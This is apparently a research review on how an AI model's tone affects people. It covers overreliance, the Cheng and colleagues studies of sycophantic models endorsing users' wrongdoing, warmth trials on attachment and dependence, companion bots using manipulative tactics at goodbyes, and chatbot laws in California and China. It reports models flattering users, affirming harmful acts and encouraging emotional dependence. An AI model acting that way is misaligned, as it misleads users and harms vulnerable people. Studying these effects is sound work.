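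In this experiment, first-person doubt hardly changed people's belief that the system was trustworthy (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.90 without doubt), but it changed how much they relied on its answers. It also lowered their wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91. Since raters also slightly penalise well-calibrated confidence, a developer who trains on ratings or aims for repeat visits could easily remove wording that helps people avoid mistakes.

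"I'm not sure, but" sounds more human than "It's not clear, but", so making an assistant more human-like doesn't necessarily increase overreliance. Based on this study, Microsoft recommends expressing doubt in the first person in its design guidance, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that developers should test them with their own users.

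### Agreement and advice

When people ask for personal advice, there is often no answer they could look up. A study published in *Science* in March 2026 examined what happens when the assistant simply takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, using three sets of prompts:

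- On 3,027 requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48% higher than the human rate, which was 39%.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate was 0%, because the researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
- On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

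The paper summarises this as models affirming users "49% more often than humans". This almost certainly means 49 percentage points, since the three figures average 49. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says "49 percent more likely", which suggests a rise from 39% to about 58%. The models' actual rate on requests for advice would be about 87%.

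These rates leave out replies that took no explicit side. The typical model took an explicit side in only about 885 of its 3,027 replies to requests for advice, or 29%. The researchers report the same pattern when they count the remaining replies in other ways.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read an AI-written reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with an agreeable or a critical version of GPT-4o. The table shows how the agreeable replies changed average ratings on a 7-point scale, compared with the critical ones.

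| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, tone also varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, stated author also varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect also appeared in messages participants wrote to the other person. After critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after agreeable ones. Yet people who received agreeable replies rated their quality 9–15% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. These ratings came from separate groups, and no participant compared the two kinds of reply side by side.

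The researchers had no neutral comparison. They told the live model to treat the user's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the reverse (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint), so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Some participants in the live chat may also have been in the right, in which case the critical model misled them. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence of overreliance, since the forum had judged those cases beforehand.

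The first experiment separated agreement from tone. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close friend, adding phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", without changing its content. Agreement raised participants' belief that they were right by about 2 points. The friendly style had no significant effect on that belief or on their willingness to make amends. The margin of error for the effect of agreement was about 0.3 points, so the study could have missed an effect of tone of roughly that size, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the effect of agreement.

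Tone had a small effect on moral trust, meaning belief in the model's integrity. The friendly style raised moral trust less when the reply sided with the user than when it criticised them, although this result was barely statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an assistant's style is unlikely to protect people from sycophancy.

When people can check the facts, they seem to trust and rely on a model less if it agrees with errors. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, those whose model agreed with factual errors relied on it only 58% of the time, and their trust fell during the task, while trust in the comparison group rose. Someone who asks a model whether they were right to skip a friend's wedding has no comparable facts to check the answer against.

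### How a formal tone can inflate trust

A plain, professional tone may make agreement more convincing. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a version of GPT-4o that either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides. The model also either praised them warmly or used a neutral, professional style. Participants rated how authentic it seemed on a 7-point scale:

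| | Warm and complimentary | Neutral and professional |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopted the user's opinion** | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| **Kept presenting both sides** | 4.03 | 3.71 |

When the model both praised and agreed with participants, many became suspicious, and one called it a "yes man". Its agreement seemed more sincere without the praise. One participant thought the neutral model agreed because "I was making good points". In a statistical analysis, the differences in authenticity carried over to trust and willingness to use the model again.

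The effects were small, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the complimentary model at 4.97 on traits such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral one at 4.81. Sun and Wang also report that participants were most likely to keep or strengthen their original opinion after talking to the neutral model that agreed with them, at 72.9% compared with 67.9% for the complimentary one. With about 56 people in each group, that difference is roughly three people.

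Sun and Wang acknowledge that their neutral style was also more formal, so the lack of praise may explain the result better than the formality does. Other evidence that a formal tone inflates trust is also indirect. "I can assist with you that" was the stiffest greeting in the trivia game and made the agent seem less human, yet it raised reliance as much as the average greeting did. Competence raised trust far more than warmth did, and people may take polished, technical wording as a sign of competence.

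A formal tone could also strengthen the effect of flattery if it makes an assistant seem more impartial. In the second experiment of the *Science* study, agreeable replies made people surer that they were right, even though every reply had a neutral, machine-like style. The effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective. Participants often described agreeable models as "objective" or "fair", although those models had only repeated the user's view.

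To test this properly, researchers would have to write the same wrong answers in formal and casual versions, keep the expressed confidence and praise constant, and count how often people accept each version.

### Calculating the harm

A wrong answer does harm only if someone accepts it. The chance that a given question ends in an accepted error is therefore

harm = chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the user accepts it if it is wrong

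Suppose a plain assistant is wrong 20% of the time and users accept half of its wrong answers. Harm is then 20% × 50%, or 10% of questions. Now suppose that training for warmth raises the error rate by the 7.4 points in the *Nature* experiment and that users accept 60% of the warmer model's wrong answers. Harm becomes 27.4% × 60%, or 16.4%. The acceptance rates and the starting error rate are assumptions, but they make it possible to see which term each design choice changes:

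| Design choice | Answer is wrong | Wrong answer is accepted | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 20% | 50% | 10.0% |
| More persuasive wording, friendly or expert, with the same accuracy | 20% | 60% | 12.0% |
| Warmth training that only lowers accuracy | 27.4% | 50% | 13.7% |
| Warmth training that also raises acceptance | 27.4% | 60% | 16.4% |
| The same model with first-person doubt | 27.4% | 45% | 12.3% |
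| First-person doubt and the original accuracy | 20% | 45% | 9.0% |

The rows with doubt assume that doubt lowers acceptance by 15 points, about the drop estimated from the Kim experiment. Of the 6.4-point rise from the plain assistant to the fully warm one, 3.7 points come from the extra errors alone and 2 from the higher acceptance alone. The remaining 0.7 comes from users accepting more of the extra errors.

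The assumed 10-point rise in acceptance may be too high. If warmth raised acceptance by only 1.7 points, as the greetings did on average, harm would be 14.2%, and nearly all of the increase would come from lost accuracy. But warmth training changes much more than a greeting, and none of these experiments measured how often people accept a warmth-trained model's mistakes.

Acceptance could also rise without any change in trust, because users may be more likely to accept errors that match their beliefs. Suppose users still accept half of the original wrong answers, which make up 20% of all answers, but the extra 7.4% repeat something the user already believes, and users accept 90% of those. Harm is then 10% + 7.4% × 90%, or 16.7%, and users accept 61% of all wrong answers. A developer who saw acceptance rise from 50% to 61% might blame the friendly tone and make the model sound colder, when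 the problem was that the model had started agreeing with users' mistakes.

An assistant that nobody believes would count as harmless under this formula, so developers also need to track how often users accept correct answers. In the example, the plain assistant is right 80% of the time. If a colder or more hesitant tone lowered acceptance of those answers from 95% to 85%, users would stop accepting correct answers on 8% of all questions, close to the 10% on which they accept wrong ones.

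## Attachment and dependence

Tone may also affect whether people come to depend on an assistant, which can harm them even if its answers are right. Researchers use the word "parasocial" for a one-sided bond with a figure that can't return it as a person would. The idea dates from the 1950s, when Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how audiences bond with television and radio performers. Unlike those performers, an assistant can reply, but the bond is still one-sided.

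A person can like an assistant's tone without being attached to the assistant. Someone who likes a chatty assistant might readily switch to another, while someone who is attached feels distress when they lose access, or turns to the assistant before friends or family. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, borrow a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to repeat it. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

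### Three separate design choices

A designer can make an assistant friendlier in at least three ways. Suppose a user ends a late chat with "Awful week. Anyway, I should get to bed."

| Design choice | Illustrative reply |
|---|---|
| Kind wording | "That does sound awful. I hope you sleep well." |
| Claim of feeling or friendship | "I love our talks. I'll miss you tonight." |
| Bid to continue the conversation | "Before you go, what did your boss say next?" |

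A reply can contain any combination of these, and even a formal reply could press the user to stay. Some companion apps, which offer users a simulated friend or partner, combine them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 1,200 replies to farewell messages on six platforms and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies implied that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and others carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

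### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice that was more professional, or an engaging voice with more expressive intonation and wording. They also randomly assigned participants to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

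In the first version of the paper, people who used either the neutral or the engaging voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used text, after the researchers controlled for time spent. The largest coefficient, for the engaging voice and emotional dependence, was −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. These advantages shrank with longer daily use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more compulsive use than heavy users of text.

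Holding time constant is risky here because the voices changed how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day in each mode would therefore match unusually keen text users with typical engaging-voice users, which could make text look worse than it is. In a revised version, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of assigned mode or topic, which is the safer result to rely on.

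An automatic classifier marked 47% of ChatGPT's text messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one, so the text group wasn't a cold control. The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that a professional manner protects people from dependence, but it can't rule out a small effect.

Time spent was more clearly associated with the outcomes. People who used ChatGPT longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, with more compulsive use and less contact with other people. But they chose how long to talk, so the loneliness might have come first. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of it, and adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't account for that change.

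Loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end (coefficient 0.88), so a month of chatting changed little. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but every group used a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. Emotional dependence was low after the first week, averaging 1.45 out of 5.

### A small group of heavy users

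The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined ordinary use. It used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most users' conversations rarely or never triggered a given classifier. For a small number of these users, a classifier could detect its cue in more than half of their conversations.

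In a survey by Phang and colleagues that received 4,076 responses, only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, though heavy users were slightly more likely to. People who saw it as a friend had more emotional conversations with it. Over time, emotional use stayed level or declined among most heavy users and increased among a few. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model's behaviour or events in these people's lives had caused the increase.

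In the trial, the 10% of participants who used ChatGPT most became more dependent and socialised less. They had most often been assigned the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. An engaging manner might therefore increase dependence indirectly, by getting people to talk longer, but only if longer use causes dependence, which the trial didn't test.

### Varying how far a model seeks a relationship

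Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing tone itself. They steered Llama 3.1 70B towards or away from seeking a relationship, using λ to set the strength. At λ = 0 the model was unchanged, at +1 it was the most sociable, and at −1 it was cold, formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the UK each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned emotional or political topics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

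The table compares people who had relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with those who had relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). All but the last two rows are differences in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Finds the model engaging | +7.4 |
| Finds it likeable | +5.4 |
| Finds it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feels understood and connected | +10.3 |
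| Feels sad when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Relies on it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Wants AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Sees it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

People became more attached to the sociable versions but didn't find them more useful or become emotionally healthier. The estimated effect on emotional health had a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a large benefit or harm to the average person over a month is unlikely.

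More relationship-seeking didn't always produce more attachment. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves of the form

outcome = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

with b positive and c and d negative. Such a curve rises and then bends down. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5. The researchers suggest that very strong emotional displays and claims of lived experience put people off.

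A made-up curve shows why the shape matters. Take 50 + 10λ − 5λ² − 7λ³:

| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 42.0 | 44.6 | 50.0 | 52.9 | 48.0 |

The two relationship-seeking versions average 7.1 points more than the two avoiding ones, but only 0.4 more than the unchanged model. Nearly all of the difference comes from making the model colder. The differences Kirk and colleagues report could likewise overstate the effect of making an ordinary default friendlier. They estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28 on this scale, already fairly close to the peak.

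### Wanting without benefiting

Enjoyment and attachment diverged over the month. In the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the distant ones more. A developer who collects ratings after single conversations would overestimate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking model a month later.

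Sadness at the end of conversations grew, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Feelings of connection and being understood declined. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Goodbyes were most common with moderately sociable versions, but the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups didn't differ significantly overall.

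Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of forming a dependency, meaning that their sadness at separation rose while their enjoyment fell. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Combined with their reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies a rise from about 21% to about 25%. For people who had a relationship-seeking version and discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more in every 11.

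Even with a model that avoided a relationship, 21% of people showed the pattern, so the measure probably picks up many mild changes that a clinician wouldn't call dependency. But at the scale of ChatGPT, a design that raises the share of people with even a mild form of wanting by four percentage points could affect a great many people.

The topic of conversation affected some outcomes more than the model's manner did. Discussing emotional matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of relationship-seeking, and left people's emotional health slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues think these conversations probably deprived people of a benefit more than they did direct harm, because people who discussed emotional topics all month had about the same emotional health as people who had only one conversation.

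### How models respond to attached users

Two 2026 studies tested what models do when a user seeks a bond. For *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) wrote 38 scripts in which a user gradually disclosed a problem such as depression or bereavement. In the seventh and last message, the user asked the model to make a commitment, such as daily check-ins, or take on a role, such as their therapist. The researchers ran every script on OpenAI's speech model, gpt-realtime, with spoken replies and again with text replies.

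The model accepted the request in 58% of spoken conversations and 63% of text ones, a difference of only two scripts. In GPT-4o's scores of the transcripts, warmth rose gradually throughout. Commitments and claims to a role were almost absent from the first three replies, rose a little at the sixth and jumped at the seventh. The request therefore seems to have triggered the commitments, although the study did not test the request without the warm build-up. The spoken replies became shorter, faster and quieter at that point, so the model could accept a relationship without sounding warmer.

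*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI by having a language model play four users, including a recently widowed retiree, in conversations of up to 12 turns. In separate conversations, the user grew steadily more attached, treating the assistant as a person, expressing affection for it, depending on it, or doing all three. In control conversations, the user did none of these. When the user did all three, six of the eight models reinforced attachment significantly more than in the control conversations, according to the main automated judge.

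Their scoring counts ordinary empathy towards a distressed user as neutral. A reply scores higher only if it encourages the user's bond with the assistant, for example by agreeing that the assistant can replace human company. Scores varied less among models from the same company than between companies, which suggests that training choices matter more than a model's size.

The size of the effects is uncertain because a second judge reached a different conclusion in 10 of 24 comparisons, and in seven of those its result went in the opposite direction. The two judges agreed on how the models ranked. Neither study had human users, so they show what models will say to an attached person but not whether those replies deepen the attachment.

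### Which choice carries the risk

No trial has separately varied kind wording, claims to have feelings, and attempts to prolong the conversation. Kirk's steering combined warmth, humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and self-disclosure, and steering in the opposite direction made the model more formal as well as colder, so any of these changes could have caused the results. Fang's engaging voice also changed several things at once.

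Some indirect evidence suggests that assistants should not claim to have feelings. In an exploratory analysis, Fang and colleagues found that people who thought ChatGPT recognised their feelings and showed concern socialised more with other people at the end of the month, while people who thought it shared their emotions were more dependent on it. This would fit with pretending to feel being more harmful than showing concern, but people who are already dependent may be more inclined to believe that an AI shares their feelings.

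Users don't seem to need chatbots to pretend to be human either. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports a survey of 140 people aged 60 to 89 in Singapore who had tried a social chatbot. Those who found it responsive and socially close were keener to use it, and those who found it more human-like were less keen. The survey measured intention to use the chatbot, not attachment to it, so it only suggests that designers could drop the human-like claims without losing these users.

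The case against bids to continue rests mostly on reasoning. These bids are meant to prolong use, and heavy use is associated with dependence. They also override a decision the user has just made. None of the multi-week trials above varied how a chatbot responds to goodbyes, so they can't show whether such bids lead to dependence.

Kind wording is the hardest to judge. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people can become dependent on general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through routine use. Someone shares a problem, gets a warm reply and is more likely to return with the next one, until the assistant replaces people they might have confided in. If so, kindness could lead to dependence even when the assistant never claims to be a friend. The argument is plausible, but a good answer in a plain tone might bring people back just as reliably.

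Claims of friendship and attempts to prolong the conversation are therefore more likely sources of risk than kind wording, though the evidence doesn't rule out kind wording. Researchers could separate the effects of these three features by giving each participant an assistant with one of the eight possible combinations for a month. With 2,000 participants, each feature would be present for 1,000 people and absent for 1,000, so the trial wouldn't have to be larger than Kirk's.

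### Relief, small averages and rare harm

Other trials and surveys give less cause for alarm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. People who wanted more social contact were more likely to see the chatbot as human (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people were not (0.03).

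Chatbots do relieve some people's loneliness or distress. Singh and colleagues cite two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, and another in which some users of Replika, a companion app, said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Relief and dependence can occur together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more signs of problematic use.

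The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two links gives an effect on wellbeing of only about −0.02 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so people who were already isolated or unhappy may instead have turned to chatbots.

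Average effects can hide rare but serious harm, so reassuring averages don't show that a design is safe for vulnerable people. Singh and colleagues cite a wrongful-death complaint alleging that a companion chatbot encouraged the suicide of a 14-year-old who was romantically attached to it, and a similar lawsuit over a 16-year-old who had become dependent on ChatGPT. If a design seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,028 people would have only an 18% chance of including at least one such case.

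Dependence is also hard to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own accounts of depending on AI didn't match some existing scales, particularly those based on time spent. On average, the young adults disagreed with the scales' statements. A developer who treats long use as proof of dependence could misclassify someone who spends all day debugging code with an assistant.

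### The harm of turning cold

Making a warm model colder can hurt people who are already attached to it. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes research on Replika users who felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. Some of the users who complained when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o felt a similar loss. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) used interviews and found distress among attached users when a companion's reply differed from what they expected.

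Kirk's trial gives a small hint of the same problem. Among people who said goodbye to the most distant version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. These people hadn't lost a warm model, so the result concerns a cold farewell rather than a sudden change. Still, designers who want to discourage dependence have reason to remove claims of friendship but keep the wording kind, and to warn people before changing a model they know.

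### What the law covers

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", as quoted by the law firm O'Melveny. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, some video-game characters and voice devices that don't sustain a relationship. According to another firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, whether the law covers any other chatbot doesn't depend on the chatbot's purpose. A general assistant that remembers its users could therefore qualify as a companion chatbot, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies still face uncertainty about general-purpose products.

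Even where SB 243 applies, it hardly affects tone. It mainly requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. For minors, it also requires regular reminders to take a break and bars sexually explicit material, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 1119* (2026). A chatbot could meet these requirements and still tell an adult, "I miss you." In September 2026, California's governor signed more bills to protect children online, including by limiting chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

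China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, address relationship-seeking design more directly. They apply to services that simulate human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. They must remind users that they are talking to an AI, show a usage reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and let people leave without trying to keep them talking. They may not offer minors virtual partners or family members. The rules prohibit some attempts to prolong a conversation, but they do not prohibit kind wording as such.

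The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the draft left open whether it covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final version excludes question-answering services, work assistants, education and customer service if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. An assistant that helps with a spreadsheet therefore falls outside the rules, but one that also offers regular companionship might not. A company must carry out a safety assessment before it adds companion features to an existing service. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that three major Chinese AI platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had recently announced they were suspending their AI agent features, though it doesn't say that the rules were the reason.

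## Politeness across languages and cultures

Most of the experiments on warmth and formality used English, in which an assistant can call everyone "you". In many other languages it has to choose a form of address, and an instruction to be "casual" or "friendly" doesn't specify which one.

### One request in four languages

Suppose a user has been waiting for an answer and the assistant needs a file again. These illustrative replies all ask for it:

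| Language | Respectful and warm | Casual and rude |
|---|---|---|
| English | I'm sorry you had to wait. Could you please upload the file again? | Upload the file again. |
| German | Es tut mir leid, dass Sie warten mussten. Könnten Sie die Datei bitte noch einmal hochladen? | Lad die Datei noch mal hoch. |
| French | Je suis désolé que vous ayez dû attendre. Pourriez-vous renvoyer le fichier, s'il vous plaît ? | Renvoie le fichier. |
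| Korean | Gidarisige haeseo joesonghamnida. Paireul dasi ollyeo jusigesseumnikka? | Pail dasi ollyeo. |

In German, "Sie" marks distance or respect, while "du" is for friends, family and children. French divides "vous" and "tu" in much the same way. The choice also affects verbs, so the commands "Lad" ("load") and "Renvoie" ("resend") are informal even though neither contains a word for "you". A German writer can sometimes avoid choosing by using an infinitive, as in "Datei bitte noch einmal hochladen" ("Please upload file again"), but this sounds impersonal.

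The replies on the left use respectful forms and are still warm, because they apologise and ask. Those on the right are casual and rude. They are ruder in German than in English because the German replies give the reader a command and also address them with a familiarity they never offered.

Korean speakers mark their relationship to the listener in the verb ending, which they can hardly leave out. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six speech styles, two of which are falling out of use. An assistant would mostly need hapsyo, which is formal and polite, or haeyo, which is informal but polite. The hae style is also informal, but it suits close friends. A developer who asks for an "informal" assistant could therefore get one that users find pleasant or insulting. Korean also has separate markers of respect for the person who performs an action. "Ollyeo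 juseyo" and "ollyeo jwoyo" are both requests for an upload in the haeyo style, but only the first includes such a marker.

In some languages, formality also changes the vocabulary. According to *LoraxBench* (2025), a test of models in 20 Indonesian languages, "me" is "kula" in formal Javanese and "aku" in casual Javanese. People use the formal register with parents, bosses and some strangers, and the wrong one can seem impolite or awkward.

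In languages with distinct polite and familiar forms, two speakers don't always use the same form with each other, so matching the user's tone is less reliable than it seems in English. A Korean grandfather might write to an assistant in the informal hae style, as he would to a grandchild, and still expect polite endings in return.

Hindi and Bengali writers also have to choose how much respect to show a person they are writing about. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) reports inconsistent honorifics in Wikipedia and predicts that models trained on it will have picked them up. In one of the paper's tests, a model wrote in English and then translated its own text, so it had to choose a level of respect that the English didn't specify.

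### Strategy or social place

Linguists disagree about whether one theory can cover all this. Brown and Levinson claim that theirs does, although cultures weigh its parts differently. In their model, a speaker judges how much an act threatens the hearer's face and softens it to match:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the threat, D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act imposes by the standards of their culture. Asking a stranger to re-upload a large file has a higher W than asking a friend the time. Honorifics are a kind of negative politeness because they show deference.

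Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the Universality of Face*, objected that Japanese speakers have to mark their relationship with the listener even when nothing threatens anyone's face. "Today is Saturday" can end in "da", "desu" or "de gozaimasu", from plain to very polite, and none of these is neutral. Matsumoto also discussed "yoroshiku onegaishimasu", which people say when they first meet and which literally asks the listener to treat the speaker well. This is an imposition in Brown and Levinson's terms, but it is polite in Japan because it acknowledges that the speaker depends on the listener.

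Ide (1989), in *Formal Forms and Discernment*, distinguished volition, in which a speaker chooses a strategy to achieve something, from discernment ("wakimae"), in which a speaker uses the form that their social place requires. Ide saw both in every language but thought discernment mattered much more in Japanese. An earlier study by Hill, Ide and colleagues (1986) supports this. They asked Japanese and American students how they would request a pen from various people, and the Japanese students' wording depended more closely on the person addressed.

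A defender of Brown and Levinson can reply that their formula also counts distance and power, so its total stays above zero even when a remark imposes nothing on the listener. That would explain the polite ending on "Today is Saturday", but only by treating the remark as a threat to face, which Matsumoto disputed. However, speakers do use honorifics strategically. For example, someone who switches to formal endings in an argument with their spouse is probably doing so for effect rather than to observe etiquette.

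If politeness is mainly strategy, a developer can start by choosing how much to soften requests and corrections, then adjust the amount for each language. If it depends mainly on social place, the developer first has to decide what place an assistant occupies. It might be closer to a shop assistant, a colleague or a ticket machine, and there is no settled custom. A kindly worded apology with the wrong verb ending still doesn't suit the relationship.

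### What people want from AI in different countries

Surveys have mostly asked people what kind of relationship they want with AI, not which register they want it to use. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one imagined future AI, such as a home manager or a wildlife monitor, and described their ideal version.

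Chinese participants rated a sense of connection with the AI 1.20 points higher than European Americans did on a 5-point scale, and control over it 0.49 points lower. African Americans fell between the other groups on connection but did not differ significantly from European Americans on control. Participants also chose between paired descriptions. Ge and colleagues coded the choices as 1 or 2 and reported averages, which convert directly into percentages:

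| The ideal AI… | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| keeps a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| behaves differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |

These differences are large, but they describe averages. Cultural group explained 17% of the variation in the wish for connection and 5% of the variation in the wish for control. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would want connection more than a randomly chosen Chinese participant in roughly one pair in five. The Chinese group was also about nine years younger than the European American group. Someone who wants a connection with an AI may still want it to use respectful forms.

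*East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) reports research on how much people expect to enjoy talking to a chatbot. In the first study, of 675 students at a Canadian university, those of European descent expected to enjoy a conversation with a friend more than one with a chatbot by 2.85 standard deviations, compared with 1.60 for those of East Asian descent. The second study involved 984 adults in the United States, China and Japan. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than to a stranger, while Americans expected the opposite.

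"East Asian" is too broad a category for these results. Chinese participants were keener on chatbots than Japanese participants. People who read about someone bonding with a chatbot approved less than those who read about a bond with a human, and this gap was about as large in Japan as in the United States. Among the students of East Asian descent, those born in Canada expected to enjoy a chatbot less than those born elsewhere did. Preferences can also differ between countries that share a language, as British and American rankings did in Prolific's data.

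Those participants only imagined a conversation, but Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had people chat with GPT-4o in their own language. In the first of their two studies, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to it about everyday subjects, and 76% said they would prefer a more human-like AI. Ratings of how human it already seemed averaged 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil. They averaged 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, so Japan and South Korea were closer to the Western countries.

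The second study tested whether more human-like design changes what people do. Its 2,400 participants came from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers varied the chatbot's presentation (including an informal tone, emojis, a human name and uneven response times) and its sociability (warmth, empathy and attempts to build a relationship). In a game where participants could entrust points to the AI, they gave the most human-like version almost exactly as many as the least human-like one, though they wrote more to it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

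Results varied by country. Brazilians who used human-like versions reported more trust and were keener to use AI again. Japanese participants who used the informal version without the extra warmth, which comes close to a cold-casual tone, reported less trust, saw the AI less as a friend and were less keen to use it again.

The Japanese result is tentative and needs further research. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had about 100 people per version in each country, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. With six outcomes, three versions and six countries, they made 108 comparisons with the plain version, and about five would look significant by chance. It's also unclear what "informal" meant in Japanese. In the first study, the researchers wrote GPT-4o's instructions in English. If they did so again, the model had to generate informal Japanese without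 a Japanese style to follow, and it may have dropped the polite endings.

### How models handle politeness

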